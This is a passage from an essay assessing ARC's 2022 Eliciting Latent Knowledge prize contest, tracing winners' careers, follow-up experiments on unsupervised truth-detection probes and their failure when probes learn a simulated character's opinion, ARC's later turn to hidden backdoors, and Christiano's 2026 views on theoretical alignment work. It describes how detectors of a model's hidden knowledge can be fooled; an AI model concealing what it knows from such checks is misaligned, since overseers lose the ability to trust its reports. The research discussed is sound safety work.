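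Leaving a topic isn't necessarily a failure. Barnes's work on testing has probably influenced AI companies more than another ELK proposal would have. But a sponsor who wanted more people working on ELK can't count Barnes and Shiller as successes. Turner did stay with his topic for years.

These seven people also give too favourable a picture of winners' careers, because someone who becomes a vice president or publishes a series of papers is easy to trace, while a student who won $5,000 and went into finance may not be. ARC could correct for this by contacting everyone who won a prize or an honourable mention and recording who replied and who did not. This would cost little and would also show how many winners had worked on alignment before the contest.

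### ELK after the contest

Experimenters took up a version of the problem within a year. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and three co-authors looked for truth inside a language model without telling it which answers were true. They turned each question into two statements, one claiming that the answer was yes and the other that it was no, and recorded the model's internal state for each. They then trained a small detector to give the statements probabilities p and q by minimising

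(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which prevents the detector from answering 50% to everything. On average, the detector's answers were about four percentage points more accurate than the model's own.

This result was encouraging, but truth isn't the only thing that differs between a statement and its opposite. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that many other features satisfy the same formula. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to each text, the detector often learned to detect whether Alice would agree, which is very like what a human simulator does. Varma had won an ELK prize with Krakovna and Kumar, so at least one winner went on to test the problem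 on real models.

Work on related questions has continued since then, including the 2026 methods for describing a model's internal state in English and for training on oversight of varying quality. It is hard to tell how much of this work the prizes caused. ARC published its technical report shortly before it opened the contest, and researchers who read the report might have started the same experiments without the prizes. To separate the effect of offering money from the effect of publishing a problem, a sponsor could publish several problems together and offer money for only some of them, chosen at random.

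ARC itself gradually moved away from the version of ELK it had described to entrants. When it announced the prizes, ARC called ELK "the focus of our current research". Later in 2022 it published a paper on the presumption of independence, which means assuming that two quantities are unrelated until someone finds a connection. ARC said that making this idea precise was an open problem central to its approach to ELK. It then turned to combining interpretability with formal verification, later to hidden backdoors in models, and eventually to the estimation methods behind its 2026 contest.

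This is a change of method more than aim, since the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still wants to know when a model's good behaviour will stop. But none of the main steps obviously built on a winning ELK proposal. In 2026, ARC called its earlier prizes "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". "Pedagogical" seems to fit the ELK contest better, since ELK was the focus of ARC's research when the contest ran. The contest could still have changed what some entrants worked on by teaching them, but that would show up in their careers and not in ARC's research.

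### How much theory there is now

In 2026 Christiano returned to ARC as executive director to work on its theoretical agenda. Four years after the ELK contest, he still thought the field undervalued this kind of research. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he estimates a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. He wants an alternative ready in case they do, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

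Christiano changed what he was working on, but he didn't cite a prize or a new grant as the reason. He chose ARC over many other options because he thought its plan was unusually promising and few people were pursuing anything similar. He also thinks that if the plan fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Money may matter more to people who lack his reputation, but his case suggests that a convincing plan can also attract a theorist.

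According to Christiano, the large majority of current alignment research tries to influence how models generalise from their training, prevent harmful behaviour, or detect misalignment. The largest exception he names is ambitious interpretability, which he considers similar to ARC's own work. A commenter thought he had left out the biggest category, the everyday work of training models to behave well. If so, theory's share is even smaller than Christiano's description implies.

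Neither gives a number of people or dollars, and any number would depend heavily on what counts as theory. ARC's contest entrants run experiments to improve their estimators, and several Alignment Project grants combine theory with experiments. The Alignment Project's £27 million is probably the largest recent sum theorists could compete for, but they shared it with experimental researchers, and in most cases it paid for about a year of work.

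The group of theorists is small, so a few decisions can change its size more than a prize could. MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024, which left several experienced theorists seeking funding at the same time. ARC had two researchers when it launched the ELK contest and now expects to grow rapidly. It also wants to hire an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible, so even an accurate count of theorists may soon be a poor measure of how much theoretical work gets done.
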